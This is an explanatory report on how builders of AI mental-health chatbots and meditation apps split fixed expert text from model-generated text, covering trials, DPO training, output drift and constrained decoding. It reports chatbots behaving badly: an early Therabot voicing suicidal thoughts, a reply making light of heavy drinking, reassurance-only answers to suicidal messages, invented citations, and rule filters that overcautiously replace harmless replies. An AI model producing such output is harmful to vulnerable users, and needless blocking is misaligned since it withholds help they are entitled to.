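Woebot Health randomly assigned 160 US adults to use a generative version (81 people) or a scripted, rule-based version (79 people) of an experimental program for two weeks (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*). Both versions offered the same few exercises, such as challenging a negative thought or writing down three things to be grateful for. In the generative version, a language model wrote parts of the conversation around those exercises, including the sentence that reflected the user's problem back to them.

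Two classifiers screened users' messages before they reached the model. One held back messages that suggested intended or recent self-harm and offered helplines instead, and the other redirected off-topic messages. The prompt forbade the model to diagnose users or give medical advice. Software then checked the format of each reply and searched it for banned words before the user saw it.

| Outcome | Generative | Rule-based |
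|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (scale of 8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems that users agreed it had understood | 98% | 69% |
| Exchanges per person | 267 | 342 |

The clearest advantage of the generative version was that it understood users' problems better. The rule-based version had to sort each problem into a category, and users told it that the category was wrong about 30% of the time, yet they were no less satisfied with it. People also couldn't easily tell which version they had. In the generative group 66% guessed correctly, compared with 34% in the rule-based group, which is what would happen if two-thirds of each group guessed "generative" regardless of the version they used.

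Nobody had a serious adverse event, and the team attributed no adverse events to the app. Two team members read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found no medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language or answer to an off-topic question. They recorded four unwanted replies. Three were in Spanish, to one user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they felt hungover. The model answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

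Everyone who wrote the trial report worked for Woebot Health, and the study team itself judged the replies. The trial was too small to establish differences between the versions, and it excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a current plan or intent. Campellone and colleagues conclude that no safety-related hallucination occurred, but their reviewers checked for forbidden content, not whether each sentence was true, and a model that mostly reflects feelings rarely needs to state a fact. The trial is better evidence for the design than for the model, because the model wrote only small parts of fixed exercises and so had little room to do harm.

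### A strategy that the model puts into words

Experts can also tell the model what to do at each step and let it choose the wording. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) tested how much expert text such a system needs. Their chatbots encouraged people to exercise more, using cognitive behavioural therapy and motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Fifteen people with psychology degrees wrote branching dialogues on 26 topics, totalling 1,876 lines.

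In the first study, 43 people each tried four chatbots. One was rule-based and delivered the scripts as written. The other three used GPT-4o. One received only a description of the topic, another was fine-tuned on the scripts, and the third received, at each turn, the conversation so far and the next steps the script allowed.

| Chatbot | Expert questions it asked | Empathy (1 to 5) | Resemblance to motivational interviewing (1 to 5) |
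|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.8% | 2.53 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o with the topic only | 12.6% | 2.99 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the scripts | 70.2% | 2.94 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4o with the scripts in its prompt | 96.4% | 3.07 | 3.74 |

The 12.6% is a slightly unfair measure of the model, which was not given the expert questions and may have asked other good ones. It matters more that users gave the model and the rule-based chatbot the same score for motivational interviewing, even though the rule-based chatbot asked nearly eight times as many of the expert questions. Users don't notice when a question they didn't expect is left out, so their ratings are a poor test for omissions.

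Script-Strategy Aligned Generation, the method in the paper's title, uses only part of the expert text. One call to the model predicts whether the next turn should ask a question, give advice or reflect what the user has said, and a second call writes the turn. For questions and advice, the model finds the experts' line and paraphrases it. It writes reflections freely. The method needed 501 of the experts' questions and 203 of their pieces of advice, or 704 of their 1,876 lines (37.5%).

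Sun and colleagues compared this method with the fully scripted prompt in a ten-day field study of 21 people. Each person used the rule-based chatbot for five days and one of the two generative chatbots for the other five. The two generative chatbots did not differ significantly from each other on any rating. For empathy, the strategy version scored 3.70 and the fully scripted one 3.54.

That is far from proof that they are equal. With about ten people in each group and the published spread of scores, the true difference in empathy could be anywhere from roughly 0.7 points in favour of the full scripts to 1 point in favour of the strategies. Both chatbots also reworded the expert text, so the comparison did not test delivering it verbatim. And the participants wanted to walk more, which is a much safer subject than depression.

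The saving in expert time is also uncertain, because Sun and colleagues counted lines but did not measure hours. The remaining lines were the questions and advice, which may be the hardest to write. But the experts would no longer have to design the branching trees, which Sun and colleagues count among the most laborious parts of scripting.

Choosing the right strategy is also difficult for a model. On a public set of labelled motivational-interviewing dialogues, GPT-4's choice matched the human label 50% of the time, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o's matched 64% of the time. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because several strategies can suit the same moment. They let the model write reflections freely because they consider reflections less risky than advice. That is probably right on average, but Woebot's remark about the hangover was a reflection, and it was a cheerful guess made without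 enough information.

Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, turned a rule-based script into a long prompt for GPT-4o. Behavioural activation treats depression by helping a person plan and carry out rewarding activities. The prompt set a goal and completion criteria for each of the session's seven phases and included good and bad sample dialogues. In early tests, the model strayed from the protocol when given more conversational freedom, so the team had it go through the phases in a fixed order.

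The chatbot then completed all seven phases in each of 48 sessions with simulated users. Ten psychotherapists and trainees rated its messages 5.90 out of 6 for safety. They were less satisfied with its clinical reasoning, because it did not properly assess whether an activity, plan or reward suited the person. They rated the simulated users only 1.23 out of 6 for difficulty. A prompt can evidently keep a session in order when the user cooperates, but a reluctant user would be a harder test.

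### Free generation under supervision

In Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot fine-tuned on therapy dialogues prepared by experts, the model writes nearly everything. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, reports on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder who were assigned to Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell more with Therabot in all three groups. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about body image and weight. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, the trial cannot show whether a scripted app would have done as well.

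Clinicians supervised the replies throughout. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant's suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Participants sent about 26,000 messages, so staff made roughly one correction per 2,000 messages. But there were only 106 participants, so up to one in eight received a reply that staff had to correct.

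Generating replies did not save labour either. *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?* (Tomasi, 2025) reports that more than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on Therabot across five and a half years. Some of that time went into versions that failed. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), the first version expressed suicidal thoughts of its own, and the second kept blaming the user's problems on her parents. The people who would have written lines for a scripted chatbot instead prepared training dialogues and read replies. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said when the results came out that no generative agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

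Experts can instead write rules about the replies, which takes less work. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two trainee clinical psychologists settle four such rules. One bars numeric targets in replies about self-harm or disordered eating, which would cover the calorie figures that Tessa gave Maxwell. The model writes freely, and then software either adds a fixed referral line or replaces the whole reply with a fixed message.

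Such rules can be overcautious. Lyu and colleagues tested them on replies to 500 health questions that sounded risky but that most models in a safety panel had classified as harmless. The final version of the rules replaced 16% of the replies, up from 6% before a revision. Clinicians had not yet approved the referral line or the replacement messages, which were placeholders, even though these are the only words in this design that a user in danger is certain to see.

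### What builders choose

Most of the published systems are only loosely controlled. Of the 21 that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, 12 used fine-tuning and 9 used prompt engineering (carefully written instructions to the model). Only a few combined several layers, such as retrieval, filters, risk classifiers and scripted exercises. Fine-tuning was the most common safeguard, but in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the fine-tuned model still failed to ask three in ten expert questions. Training material varied widely. One team used 240 examples that a psychologist had validated, another used 56,000 question-and-answer pairs, and a third combined synthetic data with public datasets that it had not adapted to its Kenyan students.

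Oversight was weaker than the technical design. Most studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Only two, the Woebot and Therabot trials, described a formal process for recording adverse events, and no study defined the term. HopeBot, which relied on prompts to screen for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance. Another chatbot cited articles that did not exist.

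Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that layered systems seemed to consistently outperform simpler ones. In one direct comparison that supports this conclusion, clinicians rated the chatbot Limbic Care higher on therapeutic alliance and overall performance when it had an extra layer of software for interpreting messages and keeping the conversation safe. But those ratings did not count harmful replies. Comparisons between different chatbots are weaker evidence because the systems had different users and tasks, and a system can look safer than it is if its team did not record adverse events. The review covers research up to July 2025 and includes few commercial products, which may have unpublished safeguards.

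### One breathing exercise, sentence by sentence

The same choice arises in the psychologist's five-minute evening exercise for a user who takes sertraline and likes to imagine a beach. *MindfulAgents* (2026) suggests a division that fits this case well. "Clinical anchors", such as the breathing ratio, stay fixed, and the model writes "narrative wrappers", such as introductions and metaphors.

A sentence should be fixed if getting it wrong or leaving it out could hurt the user without the user noticing. The model can write the sentence if a bad version would only sound odd and a personal one would be better.

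| Part | Example | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Good evening. Let's take five minutes to breathe." | Fixed, from ten approved lines | Personal promises could easily start here, and new wording adds little |
| Posture | "Rest both feet on the floor." | Fixed | The user learns the routine by ear |
| Imagined place | "The tide is out, and the sand is still warm." | Generated, two sentences | The user chose the beach, and a clumsy sentence does little harm |
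| Dizziness | "If you feel dizzy, stop counting and breathe normally." | Fixed, before the breathing | The user would not notice its absence |
| Breathing | "In, two, three, four. Out, two, three, four, five, six." | Fixed, 18 times | The count is the exercise itself |
| Return | "Let the beach fade, and listen to the room." | Generated, one sentence | It has to match the imagined place |
| Crisis line | The number for the user's country | Fixed | One wrong digit makes it useless |
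| Medication | None | No sentence | The exercise does not need one |

The greeting comes from a set of ten approved versions, whereas the MindfulAgents proposal would let the model write introductions. Boundary drift has time to develop with a user who hears the exercise every night, and ten greetings offer enough variety.

Leaving sertraline out of the prompt is the best protection against a false claim about it. The prompt has to mention the beach, but not the prescription. If the user asks about sertraline, the app can show an approved passage word for word.

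Ordinary software combines the fixed sentences with the model's output, so the model cannot shorten or reword them. The breathing section has 18 ten-second breaths, so it takes exactly three minutes. A word limit on the three generated sentences keeps the rest of the session close to its planned length.

Those three sentences can still go wrong. The model might write that the waves will wash the user's anxiety away for good, the kind of promise that Cheng and colleagues counted as a breach. But the model can write the sentences in advance for an expert to review. If the app offers 20 places and the model drafts ten versions for each, at about 45 words a version, the total is 9,000 words, which an expert can read in an hour and judge carefully in a day. A user who picks the beach every evening would then hear ten different descriptions before one repeated, and the app would need live generation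 only for places that users type in themselves.

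## Writing templates with experts and approving them

A psychologist can write one five-minute exercise in an afternoon, but an app that offers meditations for two dozen purposes, in several lengths, needs far more approved text. One way to get it is to have a model draft the templates and experts correct them. *MindfulAgents* describes this process in the most detail. The team, led by Mengyuan Wu at Columbia University, built a phone app that writes a guided meditation for each user and reads it aloud.

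### Why the team stored scripts in advance

An earlier system used Meta's Llama 2 to write meditations tailored to each participant's circumstances. Participants did not rate its sessions significantly higher than sessions made without AI, and *MindfulAgents* attributes this largely to frequent hallucinations. Bennardo and colleagues describe the same experiment more favorably, reporting that the content and audio were about as good as those of traditional meditations and that participants found them more personal. Only 14 people took part, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the system failed or that the two kinds of session were equally good. It is also weak evidence about hallucinations, because a listener can enjoy a session without noticing a false statement in it.

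Wu's team worked for five months with four experts, including a psychologist and a meditation instructor, who each had more than ten years' experience with meditation. They based the app on Unified Mindfulness, a course that the meditation teacher Shinzen Young first developed. In its main exercise, a person labels each experience as something they see, hear or feel. The course gives ordinary words exact meanings. For example, "equanimity" means letting an experience come and go without pushing it away or holding on to it, so a model that uses the word to mean "calm" teaches the wrong skill even though its guidance sounds right.

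The first prototype was GPT-4o instructed to act as a meditation coach. The experts found its language vague and often unfaithful to the course. It also hallucinated frequently and produced text in a format that the speech software could not use. Fine-tuning on course scripts removed some obvious errors, but the model still hallucinated. Automatic checks then made the output more reliable, but the output still contained errors in fine details of the course. A fourth version, with further checks against the course, fixed most of these errors but was slow and more likely to fail partway through a long script.

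That slowness led the team to write scripts in advance and store them, which also made expert approval possible. The team published only brief observations about each version, with no error counts, so the size of each improvement is unknown.

### Drafting and correcting

To draft the templates, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on definitions of the course's concepts and on meditation scripts. Some scripts came from a 14-day introductory course and taught the techniques in order. Others applied the techniques to a goal, such as handling stress. In the course scripts, the listener often picks one of two or three options and hears the matching continuation.

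The fine-tuned model then drafted 5-, 10- and 15-minute scripts for different goals. The listener makes one choice in each 10- or 15-minute script and none in the 5-minute scripts.

The app lists 25 goals, including sleep, public speaking, forgiveness and pain, and offers two levels of guidance. One template for every combination of goal, length and level would require 150 scripts, or 25 hours of audio. *MindfulAgents* does not report how many scripts the experts edited or approved.

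The experts edited a subset of the drafts in detail. They corrected departures from the course, rewrote phrases that might confuse a listener and brought the tone closer to that of a human instructor. The team then used the edited scripts as further examples for fine-tuning, and paired each one with its original draft to train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### How a model learns from an edit

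*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler way to train a language model on people's preferences. Developers had usually trained a separate model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the language model score well with that predictor. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate predictor.

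Each training example contains a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In Wu's project, the preferred answer was the script after the expert's edits and the rejected one was the model's own draft. Training keeps an unchanged copy of the model for reference. Let $r_{\text{edited}}$ be the probability that the model in training gives the edited script, divided by the probability that the reference copy gives it, and let $r_{\text{draft}}$ be the same ratio for the draft. Training tries to reduce this loss:

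$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{r_{\text{edited}}}{r_{\text{draft}}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the edited script 20 times as likely as before and the draft one-fifth as likely. The first ratio is then 100 times the second, and the loss falls to about 0.49. Each training step gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. A higher β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization* allows values from 0 to 2.

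The loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to write the expert's version. If the edited script becomes half as likely and the draft one two-hundredth as likely, the ratio is again 100 and the loss is again 0.49. This happens in practice, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists several papers that report it. One remedy is to combine DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. OpenAI recommends fine-tuning first and DPO afterwards. Wu's team used the edited scripts for both.

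Light edits may also be a poor fit for DPO. If an expert changes ten words in a 700-word script, the text before the first change is identical in both versions and cancels out of the loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that models did worse when trained on pairs with similar quality scores, and suggests that near-identical answers give an unstable training signal. But a small edit can still make a large difference in quality. Changing "hold your breath" to "notice your breath" replaces one word and could keep a listener with panic attacks from having a frightening minute.

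The team also damaged some generated scripts on purpose, for example by breaking their format, and added them as rejected answers to teach the model to tell a well-formed script from a bad one. This may have helped less than the expert edits. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that performance rose consistently when they improved the preferred answers, but hardly changed when they held those constant and varied the rejected ones.

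Their theory suggests this is because, when the rejected answers come from the reference model itself and β is 1, the best possible result of DPO is a model that writes exactly like the preferred examples. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same aim. The drafts in Wu's project did come from the model, so DPO may have added little to the fine-tuning on edited scripts. But *MindfulAgents* did not test the two separately, and Pan and colleagues studied other tasks.

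For a team with limited expert time, a few excellent edits are therefore probably more useful than a large collection of bad examples. The edits should also cover every group of goals. Pan and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that DPO does not make a good answer more likely if nothing like it appears in the training pairs. If the experts edited only scripts about sleep and stress, the training pairs would not show the model what they wanted in a script about pain.

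### Approval and storage

After training, the experts carried out what *MindfulAgents* calls "a lightweight approval process" on the finished scripts. The paper does not describe the criteria, the number of experts who had to agree or the share of scripts they rejected, so another team could copy the training but would have to design its own approval process.

The approved templates go into a database that can be searched by meaning as well as by exact words. The system files each one under a goal, a length and a level of guidance. A request for a ten-minute session on public speaking with plenty of guidance retrieves a script an expert has already approved. Experts can add templates for new situations without retraining the model.

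If a request matches no template closely, the system uses a general one. This is a sensible precaution, because a model writing freely would have the least approved material to follow when a request is unusual. The general template has to suit someone who wants help to sit with a parent's diagnosis as well as someone who is bored at work, so it should demand little of the listener and avoid long silences and instructions to revisit a memory.

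Stored text also outlasts the model that drafted it. All three parts of Wu's system run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI scheduled the smallest of these models, GPT-4.1 nano, to shut down on 23 October 2026, and GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and every fine-tuned version of them to shut down on 14 January 2027. It is also closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers can start new training only until 6 January 2027. A developer who wants to repeat the process now needs another provider or a model that anyone can download. The approved scripts would carry over unchanged, but the replacement models would behave differently from the fine-tuned ones.

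### What the expert ratings measured

Before the app plays a template, a second model, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, rewrites it for the user. To decide what information this model should receive, the team invented 12 people with different problems, such as a divorced marketing director who sleeps badly and a retired construction foreman with back pain. The model wrote scripts for each of them under two setups at a time. Two experts, who did not know which setup had produced which script, rated each script from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the course, personalisation and overall quality.

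| What the team added | Average score without it | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (compared with a general GPT model that had only a description of its role) | 5.72 | 7.76 |
| A definition of the chosen technique and its main steps, retrieved and placed in the prompt | 6.73 | 7.91 |
| Reflection content: the user's chat before the session and summaries of three related past sessions | 7.89 | 8.51 |
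| A summary of recent sleep, mood and focus ratings and the three latest sessions | 8.46 | 8.54 |

The first three gains were statistically significant and the last was not, so the team left the recent summary out of the final design.

Only the difference within each row is informative, so the rows don't show a continuous improvement from 5.72 to 8.54. The same fine-tuned setup scored 7.76 in the first comparison and 6.73 in the second, a drop almost as large as the gain from adding a definition. Between the two comparisons, the team had generated new scripts and given most of the invented people new goals. Raters may also have scored the setup lower when they saw it beside a better one.

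The significance tests seem to overstate the evidence. They rank the differences between paired scores and add up the ranks, which can total at most 78 with 12 pairs. The published value for the last comparison is 89.5, so the team probably counted several ratings for the same invented person as separate pairs. Those ratings are not independent, so counting them separately makes chance seem a less likely explanation than it is. The gain from fine-tuning is about twice the typical spread between the invented people, so it is probably real. The gain from reflection content is much smaller and less certain.

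Each score is also an average of the three scales, so a rise of 0.62 could come entirely from a rise of about 1.9 points in personalisation, with no improvement in faithfulness. This is plausible for the reflection content, which is meant to make a script more personal.

The gain from the retrieved definition is more useful to a developer. *MindfulAgents* explains that the fine-tuned model often omitted or invented details of a technique, and that the definition was meant to correct this. Sun and colleagues similarly found that putting the scripts in the prompt worked better for their exercise chatbots than fine-tuning on them. Wu's team did not try a general model with the definitions and a template in its prompt, so fine-tuning may have been unnecessary. Because OpenAI's service is closing, this setup is the first alternative to test.

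### The gap between the template and the script

*MindfulAgents* states that its process for making templates "guarantees safety and reliability", but the process can't guarantee that for the words a user hears, because the second model rewrites the templates after experts approve them. This model adjusts the tone to the user's mood, adds situations the user has described and refers to earlier sessions. Rules then check the format and ending, and speech software reads the result aloud. No expert sees that version, and the design does not include any sentences the model must leave unchanged.

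Personalising a script can lead the model to change a safety instruction. An approved template might contain the line "You can open your eyes and stop at any point." If a user tells the chatbot before the session that she always gives up on things, the model might replace that line with "This time, stay with it until the end." The new line is friendly and relevant, but it removes her permission to stop, and a format check would not catch the change.

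The ratings do not fill this gap, because the experts scored quality and did not count false statements or missing instructions. The sample was also too small to show that hallucination is rare. If the model wrote one script per invented person in each comparison, the final setup produced 24 scripts. Even if the raters had found no hallucination in any of them, the true rate could still have been as high as about 12%. None of the 12 invented people had suicidal thoughts or psychosis.

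A script can also be faithful to the course, with every term used correctly, and still be wrong or unsafe for the listener. The psychologist on the project warned that the system should not try to "fix" panic attacks on its own, and the team responded by adding prompts to detect danger and fixed fallback replies. Yet the app's list of goals includes "Panic Attack", under the heading "SOS". Some people will choose it in the middle of an attack, so an expert who approves that template has to picture a frightened listener rather than a calm one preparing for the next attack.

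OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model for 13 categories of harmful output, including instructions for self-harm, and blocks models that fail too often. These tests would not catch a wrong definition or a missing safety line either, because none of the categories covers those faults.

Elsewhere, *MindfulAgents* makes the more careful claim that the templates reduce the risk of harmful or inaccurate content. This is reasonable, since a model that starts from a sound script has less to invent. The guarantee is closer to true for the comparison version in the user trials, which played stored scripts without rewriting them, though participants in the first trial mostly ranked it last. The paper proposes that future systems keep the core instructions fixed and generate only the text around them, which would bring them much closer to meeting the guarantee.

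Some of the paper's authors have an interest in the outcome. The course scripts came from a commercial app made by Equa Health, and two of the twelve authors, Mathew Polowitz and Shawn Fallon, list email addresses there. Another author, David Creswell, co-wrote all six of the trials the paper cites as evidence for the course. These ties do not make the ratings wrong, and it is natural to ask people who know a course to help adapt it. But the paper does not identify the two raters, and a replication with raters who have no connection to the course would be more convincing.

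### A short template and its approval checklist

The template below is for a five-minute listening break at the end of a working day. The model writes only two sentences, and ordinary software inserts everything else and adds the silences.

| Start | Text | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | "This is a five-minute listening break. You can keep your eyes open, and you can stop at any time. If listening makes you uneasy, look around and name three things you can see." | Fixed |
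| 0:20 | One sentence that acknowledges what the user typed about the day | Model, 20 words at most |
| 0:30 | "Find the loudest sound around you. You don't have to like it." Then one minute of silence. | Fixed |
| 1:40 | "Now find the quietest sound you can hear." Then one minute of silence. | Fixed |
| 2:50 | "Let all the sounds come and go." Then 80 seconds of silence. | Fixed |
| 4:20 | One sentence that leads into the user's plan for the evening, chosen from a menu | Model, 15 words at most |
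| 4:30 | "The break is over. If you need to talk to someone now, the Help button lists people you can call." | Fixed |

If the user types nothing, or if the model's sentence fails a check, the software uses a fixed replacement: "Whatever kind of day it was, you can leave it alone for five minutes."

Before the template goes into the library, two experts work through this list separately:

1. Someone has checked every factual statement against a source. (This template makes none about health.)
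2. The permission to stop and the advice for uneasy listeners come before the first silence.
3. The template states who should not receive it. Here that might be people who hear distressing voices or whose tinnitus upsets them.
4. No fixed sentence promises a result or offers companionship, and the instructions for the model forbid both.
5. The expert has listened to the whole session at its real speed, silences included. A minute of silence looks like nothing on paper.
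6. Someone has pressed the Help button in each country where the app is available and called the numbers.
7. The expert has read 100 examples of each generated sentence. The typed notes behind them include a bereavement, a joke, an insult, a question about medication and a note in another language.
8. The session still makes sense with the replacement sentence.
9. The record shows both experts' names, the date and the exact text. Any later change to the fixed text cancels the approval, and so does a new model for the generated sentences.

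The experts discuss any item they disagree on and approve the template only after settling it. Item 3 only works if users tell the app whether they hear voices or have tinnitus, so approving a template can also mean adding a question to the sign-up form.

The short gaps make item 7 practical. An expert can read 100 examples of both sentences, at most 3,500 words, in about a quarter of an hour. If none contains a fault, the true fault rate for each sentence, on notes like those in the test, is probably below 3%. To run the same test on a system that rewrites the whole script, the expert would have to read 100 complete meditations, or about 40,000 words at 400 words each, and repeat that reading whenever a provider retired the model.

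## Keeping the format the same from session to session

A model that rewrites an approved template, as in *MindfulAgents*, can move or drop a part, or rename an exercise. The experts on that project asked for a stable format because they believed people practise more regularly when guidance is dependable.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of format drift in wellbeing scripts. Wu's team published no counts of format errors, and Ahalpara evaluated the chat assistant but not the meditation scripts. The closest evidence comes from experiments that repeat general prompts and from tests of models filling in forms.

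### What has to stay the same

A listener can't glance back at a spoken exercise, so small changes matter more than they would on a page. The table shows how the format of a ten-minute work break could drift from one session to the next.

| Feature | Change | Effect on the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Order of parts | The permission to stop comes after the first long silence | Someone who becomes uneasy has not yet heard that stopping is fine |
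| Length | 700 words instead of 400 | The break runs more than two minutes over |
| Pause marks | "[pause 20 seconds]" becomes "(pause)" | The speech software says "pause" and reads on |
| Names of techniques | "Noting" becomes "labelling" | In Unified Mindfulness, labelling adds a step: putting a word to each experience |
| Closing | The return to alertness is missing | The listener goes back to work, or to the car, still drowsy |
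| Markup | The model adds headings | The voice announces "Part two" in the middle of the exercise |

Pause marks affect a session's length most. A 400-word script read aloud at 130 words a minute takes about three minutes, so a ten-minute session includes about seven minutes of silence. If the speech software ignores the pause marks, the session ends after about three minutes.

The right closing also depends on the session's purpose. A session for a work break should end by bringing the listener's attention back to the room, but that ending would wake someone who had chosen a session for sleep. Each template therefore needs its own list of required parts.

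### Why the format changes

Random sampling is the most obvious cause of drift. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. At temperature 0, 30 runs would give about seven different texts from GPT-4o mini and three from Llama.

In theory, temperature 0 should give the same text every time, because the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why it often doesn't. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and the chip rounds after each addition. If it kept only three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 would come to 1,250. A different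 order can therefore give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text builds on that token.

According to *GYROval* (2026), a lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that longer outputs are more likely to vary because they contain more tokens that could change. A full meditation script is therefore more likely to vary than a single sentence.

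Past sessions can also change the format. If Tuesday's script left out its closing and the app includes that script in Wednesday's prompt, Wednesday's script may end early too. Nicholson's results suggest that models imitate earlier output. At temperature 0.7, putting each answer into the next prompt raised the average word overlap between answers from 0.52 to 0.71 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.47 to 0.63 for Llama, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such imitation helps only if the earlier script was sound, because the model can copy its faults too.

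Models also seem to be less accurate with long prompts. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models copied facts from a source into named fields. The best score for exactly correct values was 83.0% on short texts and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Length is probably not the only reason for the gap, because the transcript tasks also had more complicated forms.

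Ahalpara's chat assistant limits the problem by keeping at most 3,000 tokens of past conversation. A script writer needs even less, so the app can pass on a few facts, such as "prefers the beach" and "has a sore back", and leave out the old scripts. This also removes some of the long context in which boundary drift develops.

Editing the prompt also causes variation. When Nicholson replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, the number of different texts at temperature 0 rose from 24% to 57% of runs for GPT-4o mini, and from 9% to 27% for Llama. Some of that increase is natural, since the requests were slightly different. But a personalised app also changes the prompt every evening when it copies in the user's new notes, and a developer who tidies the standing instructions changes it for all users at once.

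Finally, the provider can change the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may put a new version behind the same name without notice. Even an announced change can break a script. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives the example of a prompt line that tells the model to answer without deliberating. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed it, but in Anthropic's tests Claude Fable 5.2 still reasoned first, except at low effort settings. The reasoning counts towards the request's token limit, so a request with a small limit can run out of tokens before the model writes any text. If an app used such a request to get one short sentence, the new version could leave a gap in the middle of the meditation.

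### Named fields and constrained decoding

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain and the kind of value each may hold. Most schemas for language models describe JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a name. The script for the work break could have ten parts: greeting, permission to stop, posture, name of the technique, first instruction, first silence, second instruction, second silence, return to alertness and help contact. Software puts the parts in order, so the model can't rearrange them. The schema leaves out any part whose text experts have fixed.

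A prompt can ask the model to follow a schema, but constrained decoding enforces it. As *ClaimDB* (2026) describes, software turns the schema into a grammar and blocks every token that would break it. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for token *i*, and let *A* be the set of tokens that the grammar allows next. The software draws token *i* with probability

$$q_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j} & \text{if } i \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

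Suppose the model is choosing the length of a silence and the schema allows only 10 or 20 seconds. The model gives "15" a probability of 50%, "10" 30% and "20" 10%, and spreads the rest over other tokens. The software removes everything except "10" and "20", then rescales their combined 40% to 100%, which gives "10" a probability of 75% and "20" 25%. The silence will have an approved length, but not necessarily the right one for that point in the exercise.

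Commercial services enforce only some of what a script needs. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists several limits that affect the design:

- The service returns required fields first, in the order of the schema, and optional ones after them. A developer who relies on the order should make every field required.
- A schema can't demand more than one item in a list. If it asks for "a list of sections", a script with one section passes. Ten separately named fields avoid this.
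- A schema can't set a minimum length for text either, so a required closing can arrive as an empty field. The app has to check for that itself.
- If the model refuses a request or reaches the token limit, the output may not follow the schema. A refusal could come after a user's note about self-harm, so the app should treat it as a possible crisis and never play whatever text arrived.
- Anthropic stores schemas separately from messages, without the same protection for health data. An app should therefore not write a user's diagnosis or medicines into the field names or permitted values.

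When a template has only two generated sentences, it is simpler for the app to request each one separately as plain text and insert it in the right place, without a schema. This takes an extra request but leaves very little formatting for the model to get wrong.

### What a valid structure can hide

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as copying a receipt into fields. Each model produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks without constrained decoding and on all 14 with it.

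Some of the valid outputs were still useless. One task called for a web search and an email, but the schema required only one action, so a model that did only the search passed. Another model filled in every field of the email but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body. Chavan's scoring gave that answer full marks because it checked only whether the fields were present. A meditation with the same five numbers in its closing field would also pass such a test.

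Large models also get the format right more often than the content. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. The scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American", so the rate of harmful errors would be lower than 20.2%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's output was valid 93.9% of the time. If that rate held for meditation scripts, someone who listened every night would get a malformed one about once every 16 nights.

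Constrained decoding may also make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a small model to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid both when the prompt asked for JSON and when a schema was enforced, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with the prompt to 48.0% with the schema. In 102 of the 104 wrong entries under the schema, the only error was the duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes. A similar error would be serious in a breathing script, where a 20-second silence after "hold your breath" would also pass a format check.

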